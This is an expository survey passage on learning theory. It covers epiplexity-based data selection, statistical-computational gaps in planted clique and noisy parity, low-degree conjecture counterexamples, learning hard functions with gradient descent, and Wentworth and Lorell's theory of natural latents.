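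In *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Su, Potapczynski and colleagues (2026) trained one small language model on each of the five largest sources they used from the Pile, a text collection. The models' average accuracy on seven standard tests had a correlation of 0.88 with the estimated epiplexity of their training data ($p = 0.05$), which is strong but based on only five points. General web pages had the highest epiplexity and accuracy, while scientific papers and computer code had the lowest. Most of the tests use everyday English, so the similarity between the training text and the tests could also explain the result.

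Su and colleagues then developed EpiSelect, which is designed to maximize epiplexity during training. It fits a curve to the loss on each source of text, accounting for the effect of training on other sources, and predicts how much the prequential area would grow with more tokens from each. If a model has seen $n$ tokens from a source and the next one lowers its loss by $\delta$, the area grows by about $n\delta$, because the final loss is now $\delta$ further below each of the $n$ earlier points on the curve. Every 1,000 steps, EpiSelect shifts the mixture toward the sources with the largest predicted growth.

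They compared it with ADO, an earlier method that favors text whose loss is falling fastest. Finzi and colleagues had found that ADO raised both estimated epiplexity and test accuracy, although its designers had not aimed at epiplexity. The table shows average accuracy on ten tests, with the standard deviation over three training runs:

| Model | No selection | ADO | EpiSelect |
|---|---|---|---|
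| 124 million parameters | 38.7% ± 0.5 | 39.4% ± 0.2 | 39.5% ± 0.3 |
| 1.3 billion parameters | 42.2% ± 0.2 | 42.8% ± 0.2 | 43.3% ± 0.1 |

EpiSelect only matched ADO at the smaller size and had a small lead at the larger one. The lead is encouraging but might come from better loss forecasts, because ADO handles the effects of one source on another more crudely. Su and colleagues ran this comparison on a newer collection, the Common Pile, after finding that the Pile was a poor test of selection methods. On the Pile, a model trained only on web pages, the largest source, outperformed one that used ADO.

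In another experiment, Su and colleagues rewarded a text generator for producing data that increased a second model's estimated epiplexity. After training on this synthetic text, the second model's average score on a set of language tasks rose from 73.9 to 76.7. But text from the generator before reward training raised it to 76.0, so most of the gain did not come from the reward. The reward did keep the generator from drifting toward near-random text, which happened when they instead rewarded learning on the current batch alone.

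Prequential and requential coding are too slow to guide every training update, so other researchers use quicker substitutes. *Compositional Objectives* (Vivekananda, Bettadapura and Subramanian, 2026) studied one that Zhang and Levin introduced. A fixed random network extracts features from an image, and a linear predictor uses them to predict the output of the network being trained. The score is higher when the predictor's weights are large and spread over many independent directions.

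They trained image networks for ten passes through ImageNet, a collection of 1.3 million images in 1,000 categories, and tested how well a linear classifier could use the resulting features. The classifier was right on 3.2% of images with the original score, and on 7.0% when the fixed network saw only partly masked images. A third version, which rewarded features for being predictable, reduced prediction error on new images by 84%, compared with 19% for the masked version, but its classifier was right on only 3.3% of images. These accuracies are low and come from two runs each, but they show that features can be much easier to predict without being more useful.

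Vivekananda and colleagues also proved that two representations can have the same score while one allows perfect classification and the other allows only guessing. To see why in a simpler case, suppose every image shows a shape that is either round or square and either red or blue, with all four combinations equally common. A representation that records only the color and one that records only the shape each contain one bit, but only the first helps sort the images by color. Finzi and colleagues raise the same concern about epiplexity, which counts the bits of structure that a model learns regardless of whether a later task needs them.

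## Why can a learner with enough data still fail to find hidden structure?

A training loss that never falls can mean that the data are noise or the network has missed a pattern. More data doesn't always help. Many problems have a range of settings where the data are enough to determine the answer but no known efficient algorithm finds it. Statisticians call this range a statistical-computational gap.

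### A clique hidden in a random graph

Suppose we toss a fair coin for every pair among a million people to decide whether the two know each other. We then pick $k$ people at random and introduce them all to one another. The result is a random graph with a planted clique, a set of nodes all linked to each other. The task is to tell this graph from an ordinary random one, or to find the $k$ people.

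Cliques also arise by chance. In a random graph with $n$ nodes, the expected number of cliques of size $k$ is

$$\binom{n}{k}\,2^{-k(k-1)/2}.$$

In a random graph with a million nodes, the expected number of cliques is about 130 for cliques of 33 nodes, 1/2,000 for cliques of 34 and $2^{-142}$ for cliques of 40. A clique of 40 is therefore almost certainly planted. In very large random graphs, the largest clique likely to occur by chance has about $2\log_2 n$ nodes. For a million nodes this formula gives about 40, which somewhat overstates the true limit. *Computational Complexity of Statistics* (2025) explains that exhaustive search can identify a planted clique slightly larger than the limit, but no procedure can identify one slightly smaller. An exhaustive search for a clique of 40 in this graph has about $10^{192}$ sets of nodes to check.

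Efficient methods need a much larger clique. The simplest method is to count each person's acquaintances. People have about 500,000 each, with a standard deviation of 500. Members of a clique of 10,000 have about 5,000 extra, which gives them the highest counts. Members of a clique of 1,000 have only about 500 extra, which is too few to stand out among a million people.

A better method writes the graph as a table, with 1 for each link and −1 for each missing link, and computes the table's largest eigenvalue. Chance alone gives about $2\sqrt{n}$, which is 2,000 for a graph of $n$ = 1,000,000 nodes. A clique of $k$ nodes, with $k$ larger than $\sqrt{n}$, raises this to about $k + n/k$, or 2,500 for a clique of 2,000. When the clique has only 1,000 nodes, the two values are equal and the signal disappears.

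Counting small patterns runs into the same limit. For a pattern such as a triangle, one can multiply the table's entries along its links and add up the products over every place the pattern could go. The clique raises this sum by about

$$\frac{(k/\sqrt{n})^{v}}{\sqrt{a}}$$

standard deviations, where $v$ is the number of nodes in the pattern and $a$ is the number of ways to map the pattern onto itself (2 for a single link, 6 for a triangle). A clique of 100 shifts the count of links by 0.007 standard deviations and the count of triangles by 0.0004. Below $\sqrt{n}$, each larger pattern is a weaker clue.

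However, combining the many patterns of each size lowers the threshold by a constant factor. Kunisky and Mao (2026) proved in *Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted $\Theta(\sqrt{n})$-cliques* that combining all tree-shaped patterns works for cliques down to $\sqrt{n/e}$ nodes, about 607 here, which matches the best earlier fast method. Slightly more complicated patterns work down to about 332 nodes, in time about $n^{2.37}$. Their methods can find a clique of about 76 nodes in time $n^{4.2}$, where earlier ones needed $n^{5}$. For a million nodes, $n^{4.2}$ is still about $10^{25}$ steps, ignoring constant factors.

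The computation needed rises quickly as cliques get smaller, because methods for finding smaller cliques often have to guess some of the members. Two members of a clique of 500 have about 250,000 common acquaintances, and the other 498 members are about as easy to find among those acquaintances as a clique of 1,000 is in the whole graph. But a random pair will both belong to the clique only about once in four million tries. For a clique of 40, the method would have to guess about ten members, which takes about $10^{44}$ tries if the sets of ten are chosen at random.

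All these methods need a clique whose size is at least some fixed fraction of $\sqrt{n}$. If the clique grows more slowly than that, say as $n^{0.49}$, no known polynomial-time algorithm finds it.

Some hidden structures have no statistical-computational gap. *On Statistical-Computational Gaps in Graph Combinatorial Testing Problems* (2026) studies graphs whose links have normally distributed weights, with slightly higher weights on a hidden set of links. If a hardness conjecture holds, there is a gap when the hidden links form a clique or a thick path. There is no gap when they form a star, a spanning tree or a perfect matching, which pairs off all the nodes.

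### A parity hidden in noise

In the noisy parity problem, the learner sees strings of random bits, each with a label. The label is the parity of the bits at certain secret positions (1 if the number of ones there is odd), but it is flipped with some fixed probability. *Quantum approaches to learning parity with noise* (2026) defines the task as recovering the secret positions from such samples.

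Suppose the strings have 100 bits and 10% of the labels are wrong. The secret takes 100 bits to state, one for each position. Each label provides at most $1 - H(0.1) = 0.53$ bits about it, where $H(0.1)$ is the entropy of a 10% chance, so about 190 samples have enough information. 300 samples leave a comfortable margin, because the correct secret disagrees with about 30 labels, while the chance that any wrong one disagrees with 45 or fewer is below one in 100,000.

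Without noise, the problem is easy. Each sample is a linear equation modulo 2, as in this example with three bits:

$$s_1 + s_3 = 1, \qquad s_1 + s_2 + s_3 = 0, \qquad s_2 + s_3 = 1.$$

Adding the first two equations gives $s_2 = 1$. The third then gives $s_3 = 0$, and the first gives $s_1 = 1$. This method, Gaussian elimination, takes about $md^2$ steps for $m$ samples of $d$ bits, according to *Computationally Efficient Replicable Learning of Parities and Applications* (2026). For 100 bits and slightly more than 100 samples, that is about a million steps.

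One wrong label is enough to make the answer wrong. If the first equation had been $s_1 + s_3 = 0$, the solution would have been 101 instead of 110. For a 100-bit secret, elimination typically adds about 50 equations to obtain each bit. The sum of 50 labels that are each right 90% of the time is right with probability $\tfrac12 + \tfrac12(0.8)^{50}$, or about 0.500007.

One way around this is to run elimination on random batches of 100 samples until a batch has no wrong labels. About one batch in 38,000 qualifies, and checking each answer against other samples identifies it. A laptop can therefore solve the 100-bit problem, even with only 190 samples, which raises the number of attempts to millions. But the number of attempts grows exponentially with the number of bits. With 1,000 bits, the method needs about $10^{46}$ batches, even though about 1,900 samples contain enough information to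 determine the answer.

In 2003, Avrim Blum, Adam Kalai and Hal Wasserman published an algorithm whose running time is exponential in $n/\log n$ instead of $n$. It adds samples that agree on a block of positions, so those positions cancel. Each addition makes the labels less reliable, and the algorithm needs almost as many samples as steps.

### How the earlier measures treat the secret

Suppose a million labels are noisy parities of their inputs, all computed with the same irregular 1,000-bit secret. The best predictor contains the secret, computes one parity per sample and is right 90% of the time. It is short and fast, and relative to a family of predictors that includes it, the inputs carry 0.53 bits of V-information about each label. The epiplexity is about 1,000 bits because the predictor contains the secret, even though no feasible method can find that predictor from the data.

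Including the 1,000-bit secret in a two-part code saves 0.53 bits per label, so it shortens the total code after about 1,900 samples. That is also when the data contain enough information to determine the secret. Epiplexity therefore counts the secret as structure as soon as an observer with unlimited computation could work it out.

The result is different if the secret is random and the measure averages over all possible secrets. The table shows the best efficient model in each case, assuming that noisy parity is hard and leaving out the bits needed to encode the input strings:

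| Secret | Wrong labels | Bits for the model | Bits for a million labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 10% | About 1,000 | About 469,000 |
| Random | 10% | A few dozen | About 1,000,000 |
| Random | None | The length of an elimination program | About 1,000 |

When the secret is random, a model has to find it from the samples while it runs, so the search is part of the model's running computation. If the labels are noisy, this search is infeasible and the labels count as random. Without noise, the model can use Gaussian elimination on the first thousand or so samples to find the secret, then predict the remaining labels perfectly.

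The average over secrets is a better guide to what a learner can find, but it requires deciding which parts of the data could have been different. The key is the obvious choice for a cipher, but there is no obvious choice for a collection of books or photographs.

### Evidence that the gaps are real

No one has proved that either problem is hard. As with one-way functions, a proof would also show that P ≠ NP, but P ≠ NP alone would not be enough.

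One kind of evidence that a problem is hard is a reduction, an efficient procedure that turns instances of one problem into instances of another. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) describes a reduction from planted clique to sparse principal component detection, the problem of detecting extra variation in the data along a direction that involves only a few variables. An efficient algorithm for certain settings of that problem would also find cliques that no known efficient algorithm can find. Reductions show that many problems are likely to be hard together, but this evidence depends on the original problem being hard.

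Another approach is to prove that a broad class of algorithms fails. A statistical-query algorithm chooses a function of a sample and its label, and receives the function's average to within some tolerance instead of individual samples. Parities of different sets of bits are uncorrelated, so any bounded function's squared correlations with all the parities add up to at most 1. With a tolerance of one in a thousand, each query can therefore rule out at most a million secret sets. For 100 bits there are about $10^{30}$ possible sets, so the algorithm needs about $10^{24}$ queries.

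This bound also holds when there is no noise, even though elimination then finds the secret in a million steps. The bound does not apply to elimination because elimination combines individual samples exactly. A statistical-query bound is therefore good evidence that methods based on averages will fail, but weak evidence that algebraic methods will.

The low-degree method covers tests that compute a polynomial of the data, such as the pattern counts above. A count of triangles, for example, has degree 3. Let $Q$ be the distribution of pure noise and $P$ the distribution with hidden structure. The advantage at degree $d$ is

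$$\max_{f}\ \frac{|\mathbb{E}_P f - \mathbb{E}_Q f|}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}_Q f}},$$

where $f$ ranges over polynomials of degree at most $d$. For many problems, this advantage becomes large at about the point where the best known algorithms start to work.

In 2018, Samuel Hopkins conjectured that this agreement is general. In the polynomial-time version, suppose that $P$ treats all nodes alike and that the advantage stays bounded up to degree $(\log n)^{1+c}$ for some $c > 0$. Then no polynomial-time test should reliably detect the structure once a fixed fraction of the entries is replaced with coin tosses. The noise is meant to rule out fragile methods such as elimination.

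A stronger version predicted that if the advantage stays bounded up to degree $D$, detection takes roughly $n^{D}$ steps. Buhai, Hsieh and colleagues (2025) disproved it in *The Quasi-Polynomial Low-Degree Conjecture is False*. They constructed a hidden structure that gives no advantage up to a degree that is a fixed power of $n$, but a test based on error-correcting codes detects it in about $n^{\log n}$ steps.

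*The Polynomial-Time Low-Degree Conjecture is False* (Mao, 2026) then disproved the polynomial-time version. In Mao's graphs, every node has a hidden vector of bits, and a random algebraic rule determines from two nodes' vectors whether they are linked. Any small set of links looks exactly like coin tosses. To detect the hidden structure, Mao's test takes a small part of the table of links, creates new rows by multiplying existing rows together, and uses elimination to check whether all the columns are independent. They almost always are in a random graph, but they are not in Mao's graphs, even with a little noise, because the noise leaves enough columns unchanged. The test runs in time proportional to the size of the graph. Mao developed the construction with help from GPT-5.6 and used GPT-6 to speed up the test.

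Neither counterexample gives a way to find planted cliques, but they show that a low-degree bound alone does not prove that a new problem is hard. Mao suggests that a corrected conjecture should exclude hidden algebraic structure that an efficient test can still detect after noise is added, but how to do this is an open problem. Mao also cites a result for distributions that stay the same under every rearrangement of the data's entries. For these, if low-degree tests fail at a high enough degree, even an observer with unlimited computing power cannot detect the structure after noise is added.

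Limits on sum-of-squares algorithms, a hierarchy of increasingly powerful optimization methods, are further evidence that planted clique is hard. *Multiple Planted Structures Below $\sqrt{n}$* (2026) extends such limits, and statistical-query bounds, to graphs with several separate planted cliques. Kunisky and Mao point out that the known sum-of-squares bounds don't quite cover every clique size below $\sqrt{n}$.

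### Hidden Markov models

Many statistical models explain data by a variable the learner never sees. In a hidden Markov model, this variable is a state that changes at random from step to step, and each state produces a visible symbol with certain probabilities. Once the current state is known, earlier symbols do not help predict later ones.

A hidden Markov model can generate noisy parity data. It produces 1,000 random bits one at a time, and its hidden state records the current position and the parity of the secret bits so far. This takes about 2,000 states. After the last bit, it outputs the parity as the label, with a 10% chance of error, and starts again. Anyone with the model's probability table can track the state and predict 90% of the labels correctly. Learning the table from the output would mean solving noisy parity. In 2005, Elchanan Mossel and Sébastien Roch used this connection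 to show that learning hidden Markov models in general is at least as hard as noisy parity.

They also showed that a large class of these models is easy to learn, namely those in which each hidden state affects the next symbol in a way that no mixture of the other states can reproduce. A learner can then find the number of hidden states from a table of how often each symbol follows each other symbol, and can work out the probabilities from counts of three symbols in a row. The more alike the states' effects are, the more samples this takes. In the parity model, the two states at each position have identical effects until the label appears. Any set of symbols that leaves out the label or one of the secret positions looks like coin tosses, so counts of short sequences give no information about the secret.

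*Learning Latent Algebraic Structure from Ambiguous Set Observations* (2026) similarly shows that, if noisy parity is hard, no efficient learner that only receives samples can recover certain hidden algebraic structures, even approximately.

### What gradient descent finds

Gradient descent adjusts a network using averages over samples, so statistical-query bounds usually apply to it. A sparse parity depends on only $k$ of $n$ input bits, so there are far fewer possible secrets. There are about 250,000 ways to choose 4 bits from 51, and about 13 billion ways to choose 10. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022) explains that, with a constant level of noise, gradient descent on any network needs at least $n^{\Omega(k)}$ steps, where the exponent grows in proportion to $k$. In the paper's experiments, many kinds of network learned sparse parities in close to this number of steps.

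The training curves gave little sign of this progress, although other measurements showed the networks improving throughout. A calculation for a single neuron suggests why. Suppose there are 51 inputs, each 1 or −1, the secret contains 4 of them, and the neuron starts with equal weights on all the inputs. It outputs the weighted sum of its inputs if that sum is positive and zero otherwise. At the first step, the average push on the weight of a secret input is about 0.0011 in size, compared with 0.00007 for any other input. The push from one sample is either 0 or ±1, so it takes about 380,000 samples for the average push on a secret input to match the random variation. The weights can therefore start to favor the right inputs long before the network's predictions improve.

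On small training sets, some networks learned the general rule only long after they had fitted the training examples. In another case, training all the layers together succeeded where training one layer at a time could not.

Some functions are much easier because a network can learn them in stages. Compare these two functions of 100 inputs that are each 1 or −1:

$$f = x_1x_2x_3x_4, \qquad g = x_1 + x_1x_2 + x_1x_2x_3 + x_1x_2x_3x_4.$$

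The first function is a parity of four inputs, and no smaller group of inputs gives any information about its value. In the second, $x_1$ alone is correlated with the output. Once the network has learned to use $x_1$, it only has to find one more input to learn the next term, and so on.

In 2023, Emmanuel Abbe, Enric Boix-Adserà and Theodor Misiakiewicz defined a function's "leap" as the largest number of new inputs that any stage requires, when the terms are ordered to make that number as small as possible. The leap is 4 for $f$ and 1 for $g$. They conjectured that, for functions that depend on only a few of the $n$ inputs, standard training takes about $n^{\max(L,2)}$ steps, where $L$ is the leap. They proved a version of this for two-layer networks trained with a modified procedure on some functions of normally distributed inputs. Ignoring constants, the conjecture predicts 100 million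 steps for $f$ and 10,000 for $g$, although programs for the two functions have similar lengths and running times.

These limits do not apply to every use of gradient descent. In 2020, Abbe and Colin Sandon showed that a specially designed network, trained on one sample at a time with precise enough arithmetic, can imitate any efficient learning algorithm. Such a network could learn a noiseless parity by elimination. Ordinary networks have no such algorithm built in, and they fail on large noiseless parities that elimination solves easily.

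### Results from 2026

The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026 did not directly affect planted clique or noisy parity. As Szeider notes, it did mean that every lower bound that depended on the hypothesis rested on a false assumption. Under one such bound, the exponent of $n$ in the time needed to find a clique of size $k$ in an arbitrary graph had to grow in proportion to $k$. But that bound concerned the hardest graphs, so it was never direct evidence about cliques planted in random ones.

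Researchers have made more progress on learning with errors, a relative of noisy parity that uses arithmetic modulo a larger number $q$ and adds small errors to the results. Hu (2026) proved in *A Provable Subexponential-Time Algorithm for LWE from $n+o(n)$ Samples* that, for certain ranges of $q$ and error size, an algorithm can distinguish slightly more than $n$ such samples from random ones in time exponential in $n/\ln\ln n$. This running time grows only slightly more slowly than an exponential in $n$, because $\ln\ln n$ is still less than 3 when $n$ is a million. The proof does not cover the structured version of the problem that the encryption standard ML-KEM relies on.

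Anthropic's quantum attack, published on November 30, concerns the mathematics behind ML-KEM and the signature standard ML-DSA. Otto reports that a review group of 21 cryptographers estimated that breaking the encryption in use would take at least a 302-digit number of quantum operations. Anthropic said the result made it somewhat less confident in the two standards over the long run. Martin (2026) reports in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that three other papers Anthropic released with the attack support the security of encryption based on lattice problems, a family that includes learning with errors.

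None of these results gives a polynomial-time algorithm for noisy parity, or for planted cliques that grow more slowly than $\sqrt{n}$. AI companies may have relevant results that they have not published. Basu and Sabin reported on November 28 that Aaronson was "virtually certain" that the companies were holding back major discoveries in cryptography. On December 2, US agencies disclosed discoveries that affect some algorithms, but outsiders do not know which ones, so they cannot tell whether any of these problems has become easier.

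## What do natural latents guarantee for reasoners with unlimited computation?

Two models can make identical predictions about the same data but explain them with different hidden variables. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine argued that whole theories of the world can differ in this way. Yet people seem to divide up the world in much the same way. A child can learn a new word from a handful of examples, which would be impossible if every conceivable meaning were a serious candidate. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) looks for conditions under which one reasoner's concepts are certain to translate into another's. These reasoners could be people from different cultures, a person and an AI system, or supporters of an old scientific theory and a new one.

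### Mediation and redundancy

Suppose Alice and Bob each have a probabilistic model of two observables, $X_1$ and $X_2$, and both models give the same joint distribution over them. Each model has a latent, a variable that appears in the model but not in the data. Alice wants to be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever latent Bob uses.

Both latents must account for everything that connects the observables. This condition is called mediation, and it means that the observables are independent given the latent $\Lambda$:

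$$P(X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda) = P(X_1 \mid \Lambda)\,P(X_2 \mid \Lambda).$$

The other condition, redundancy, is that each observable alone determines the latent. There must be functions $f_1$ and $f_2$ such that

$$\Lambda = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2).$$

A natural latent satisfies both conditions.

The standard example is a gas at a uniform temperature in a sealed container. Let $X_1$ and $X_2$ be the positions and velocities of all the molecules in two separate regions, each with a very large number of molecules. The temperature is very nearly a natural latent. Anyone could work it out from either region, and once they know it, the molecules in one region give no further information about those in the other.

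A latent that specifies only whether the temperature is above 50 °C is redundant but does not mediate, because a more exact reading from one region would still help predict the other. A latent that combines the temperature with an unrelated die roll mediates but is not redundant, because the die roll can't be inferred from either region.

### A mediator determines every redundant variable

Let $M$ be any mediator and $R$ any redundant variable, so that $R = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2)$. Fix a value $m$ of $M$, and let $p$ be the probability that $R = r$ given $M = m$. The observables are independent given $m$, so $f_1(X_1)$ and $f_2(X_2)$ are too, and the probability that both equal $r$ is $p^2$. But the two functions always agree, so that probability is also $p$. Therefore $p = p^2$, so $p$ is 0 or 1. Each value of $M$ allows only one value of $R$, so $R$ is a function of $M$.

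A natural latent is both a mediator and a redundant variable. Every mediator determines every redundant variable, so a natural latent is the smallest mediator and the largest redundant variable. Two natural latents for the same observables therefore determine each other and differ only in their labels, like temperatures in Celsius and Fahrenheit.

Bob's latent is a mediator, so if Alice's latent is natural, it is a function of Bob's. Wentworth and Lorell also proved that only a natural latent gives this guarantee. $X_1$ and $X_2$ are each mediators, because nothing about a variable remains uncertain once its value is given. Bob could use either one as his latent, so Alice's latent must be a function of $X_1$ alone and also of $X_2$ alone, which is the redundancy condition.

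The guarantee covers calculating Alice's latent from Bob's, but not the reverse. If Bob's latent is the path of every molecule between the two regions, Alice could calculate the temperature from those paths, but Bob could not recover the paths from the temperature. The temperature also doesn't have to be a separate item in Bob's model. Wentworth and Lorell expect that systems able to pass along only limited information will often represent natural latents, because these are the smallest mediators, but they have not proved this.

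A reviewer of an earlier post, *Natural Latents: The Math* (2023), pointed out that a reasoner with plenty of computation might replace the concept of a tree with a complete classification of types of tree. The classification would still contain the information in the original concept, but extracting it might take work. The reviewer also noted that the theory requires both reasoners to have the same or very similar observations, and that it does not explain how to divide a stream of data into observables.

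### Approximate latents

Real observables rarely satisfy the conditions exactly, so the theory measures the errors in bits. The mediation error is $I(X_1;X_2 \mid M)$, the information that the observables still share given $M$. The redundancy errors are $H(R \mid X_1)$ and $H(R \mid X_2)$, the entropy left in $R$ given each observable. If the mediation error is at most $\varepsilon_{\text{med}}$ and each redundancy error is at most $\varepsilon_{\text{red}}$, then

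$$H(R \mid M) \le \varepsilon_{\text{med}} + 2\varepsilon_{\text{red}}.$$

To see why, split the entropy of $R$ given $M$ into the part that $X_1$ would remove and the part that would remain:

$$H(R \mid M) = I(R; X_1 \mid M) + H(R \mid X_1, M).$$

The last term is at most $\varepsilon_{\text{red}}$. The other term is at most the information that $X_1$ has about $R$ and $X_2$ together. Of this, at most $\varepsilon_{\text{med}}$ is about $X_2$, and at most $\varepsilon_{\text{red}}$ is about $R$ given $X_2$.

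The post *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* (2024) leaves open whether low entropy in this sense means that some function of $M$ usually equals $R$. It does, because the best guess at a variable is wrong with probability at most half the variable's entropy in bits.

Wentworth and Lorell work through an example with a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. Someone flips it in two batches of 1,000 and notes the median of each batch (whether heads or tails came up more often). The bias mediates exactly between the two batches. The first batch determines the first median, and the second batch leaves only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about it, because the two medians rarely differ unless the bias is close to 1/2. By the formula, knowing the bias leaves at most 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the first median. Since one of the two redundancy errors is zero, this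 limit can be lowered to 0.058 bits. The actual uncertainty is about 0.041 bits.

The median is not a good natural latent, because the two batches have more in common than which side came up more often. They share about 3.9 bits of information, and about 2.9 of those remain given the median. A more detailed summary of the first batch leaves less shared information, but it is also harder to reproduce from the second batch:

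| Summary of the first batch | Bits still shared given the summary | Entropy of the summary given the second batch | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.9 | 0 | 3.9 |
| Median | 2.9 | 0.06 | 3.0 |
| Share of heads, in 10 equal ranges | 1.0 | 0.4 | 1.4 |
| Share of heads, in 100 equal ranges | Under 0.1 | 2.8 | 2.8 |

The theorem also holds for more than two observables, but the proven bound on the error grows with the number of observables. Wentworth and Lorell therefore suggest treating 1,000 die rolls as two observables of 500 rolls each.

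### When natural latents exist

An exact natural latent exists if and only if some constraint $f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2)$ between the observables meets two requirements. The constraint must always hold (redundancy), and the observables must be independent given the functions' shared value (mediation).

For example, let $X_1$ and $X_2$ be random integers from 0 to 3 that always have the same parity but are otherwise independent. Their parity is a natural latent, but only because some pairs, such as 1 and 2, never occur. If every pair of values were possible, $f_1(x_1)$ would have to equal $f_2(x_2)$ for all of them, so the latent would have to be constant. A constant mediates between the observables only if they are independent.

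If the parities differ in one draw out of a hundred, every pair becomes possible and there is no longer an exact natural latent. The parity of $X_1$ is still a good approximate natural latent, with a single error of 0.08 bits. Peter Gács and János Körner studied exact redundancy in 1973 and found that the largest variable determined by each of two observables on its own can contain far less information than the observables share.

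Two flips of a coin with unknown bias have no useful natural latent, even an approximate one. If the bias is uniformly distributed, the flips share 0.08 bits, but neither flip provides much information about the bias. A constant latent has a total error of only 0.08 bits, but it accounts for none of the shared information. Whether an error is small therefore depends on how much information the observables share.

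With three or more observables, a natural latent can also fail to exist because only some of the observables share a piece of information. Suppose three newspapers report the same weather, and two of them also report the same football score. A mediator must include the score, but a redundant variable cannot, because the third newspaper does not print it.

Natural latents can also connect a system's states at different times. If one quantity stays almost unchanged while everything else about the system gets scrambled, that quantity is approximately a natural latent between an early state and a late one.

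### Latents that include noise

*Natural Latents: The Math* used a weaker form of redundancy, which requires only that once you know either observable, the other gives no further information about the latent. Latents that meet this weaker condition are called stochastic, and those defined above are called deterministic.

A reader of *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* (2025) suggested an example. Suppose the temperature determines whether your mirror is foggy and whether you have goose pimples, and both change at the same threshold. Once you have looked at the mirror, you can't learn anything more about the temperature from your skin, but you still don't know the exact temperature. The temperature is a stochastic natural latent, and the deterministic one is whether the temperature is above or below the threshold.

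A stochastic natural latent can also contain irrelevant noise. For example, it could consist of a coin's bias together with the rainfall in Honolulu on a particular day. Two stochastic natural latents give the same information about the observables but may not determine each other, so the guarantee of translation is weaker.

Wentworth and Lorell conjectured that whenever an approximate stochastic natural latent exists, a deterministic one exists with errors of comparable size. They published a proof in August 2025. In *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent*, Harwood and Gillen (2026) describe finding a fatal flaw in the proof. The theorems on translation did not depend on it because they use only the deterministic definition.

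The conjecture is now proved. Lorell (2026), in *Redux*, published a new proof in August, written with the help of language models and checked in Lean. For any two observables with finitely many values, there is a function $\Gamma$ of the observables such that, for every latent $V$,

$$I(X_1;X_2 \mid \Gamma) + H(\Gamma \mid X_1) + H(\Gamma \mid X_2) \le C\,[I(X_1;X_2 \mid V) + I(V;X_1 \mid X_2) + I(V;X_2 \mid X_1)].$$

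Lorell proved this with $C = 1771$. Others have since lowered the constant to 96 and shown that it must be at least 1.948. They have also extended the result to any number of observables, with a limit that depends on that number.

The theorem compares sums of errors, and a stricter version that compares mediation errors separately is false. Let $X_1$ be a fair bit and $X_2$ a copy that is wrong 10% of the time, so that they share 0.531 bits. Consider a latent that equals $X_1$ with probability 1% and is otherwise blank. Conditioning on it lowers the shared information to 0.526 bits, with a redundancy error of 0.005 bits. No function of the observables can match this, because a constant leaves all 0.531 bits and any other function has redundancy errors of at least 0.469 bits.

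With $C = 96$, the theorem is still too weak to be useful for the coin. The bias has no mediation error. Each of its two redundancy errors is about half a bit, because adding the second batch to the first makes the estimate of the bias more precise by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$. The theorem therefore guarantees a deterministic latent with a total error of at most about 96 bits, but a constant latent has an error of only 3.9 bits, and the ten ranges have an error of 1.4. Lorell expects the best value of $C$ to be between about 2 and 5.

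These half-bit errors stay the same size as the batches get longer, but they matter less because the batches share more information. With a million flips in each batch, the batches share about 8.9 bits.

### A version for single strings

The theory also has an algorithmic version that uses Kolmogorov complexity instead of probability. It applies to Solomonoff inductors, ideal reasoners that consider every program that could have produced their data and give more weight to shorter programs. No computer can carry out this procedure exactly.

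The observables are now strings $x_1, \dots, x_n$. A fixed universal machine $T$ produces each one from a shared string $\Lambda$ and a separate string of details, so that $x_i = T(\Lambda, \phi_i)$. The two conditions become statements about length:

- Mediation: $\Lambda$ and all the details together are nearly the shortest description of the whole collection.
- Redundancy: for each $x_i$ separately, $\Lambda$ and some string of details are nearly the shortest description of $x_i$ alone.

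Mediation means that $\Lambda$ must include anything two of the strings share, because the description would otherwise repeat it. $\Lambda$ also cannot include anything missing from one of the strings without violating redundancy, because it would make that string's description too long. If $M$ mediates and $R$ is redundant, then $K(R \mid M)$ is at most of the order of the slack in the two conditions plus $\log K(x_1, \dots, x_n)$. A short program can therefore compute either of two natural latents from the other.

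This could explain how a customer in a foreign bar can point at an unfamiliar drink and get another of the same kind. If the customer and the bartender have both found the natural latent for that kind of drink, their versions are nearly equivalent, and one example is enough to show which kind the customer means. When there are several kinds, both can look for a way to group the drinks so that those in the same group share information but those in different groups don't. At most one such grouping exists. Real drinks of different kinds have a lot in common, such as being liquids in containers, so the customer and bartender must also take the same background knowledge for granted.

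Vanessa Kosoy, a researcher on the mathematical theory of agents, noted that this version lacked worked examples. She suggested constructing them by taking a program $\Lambda$ that has high Kolmogorov complexity and halts on every input, and running it on each of the long random strings $\phi_1, \dots, \phi_n$. With high probability, $\Lambda$ should be a natural latent for the outputs. The program is the structure and its input is the noise, as in the definition of sophistication.

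The suggested construction works if we add the condition that a short program can recover both $\Lambda$ and $\phi_i$ from each output. The simplest case is a program that prints 10,000 fixed random bits followed by its input. Without this condition, the construction can fail. Suppose the program contains a random 1,000-bit string and uses it as a one-time pad on a 1,000-bit input. Each output on its own is a random 1,000-bit string, but the program and its input take about 2,000 bits to describe, so redundancy fails.

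Kosoy also objected that real categories depend partly on what people care about, which a theory based only on description length leaves out.

### Where unlimited computation enters

The redundancy condition requires the functions $f_1$ and $f_2$ to exist but puts no limit on how long they take to compute. The theorem also implies that a function translating Bob's latent into Alice's exists, but this function too may be arbitrarily hard to compute. Wentworth and Lorell therefore describe translation as possible "in principle", and add that the reasoners still have to work out which words refer to which latents.

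Suppose two observables each contain the same product of two large primes, and each observable adds its own random noise after the product. Bob's latent is the product and Alice's is the pair of primes. Both are natural latents, so each determines the other. Translating Alice's latent into Bob's is easy, but translating Bob's into Alice's requires factoring the product. Computing Alice's $f_1$ and $f_2$ also requires factoring it.

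In the algorithmic version, the bound on $K(R \mid M)$ likewise does not limit the translating program's running time. Reading the latent from a string can be even harder than factoring. One short program for the task runs every program of a certain length in parallel until a particular one halts, and no computable function of that length bounds how long this takes.

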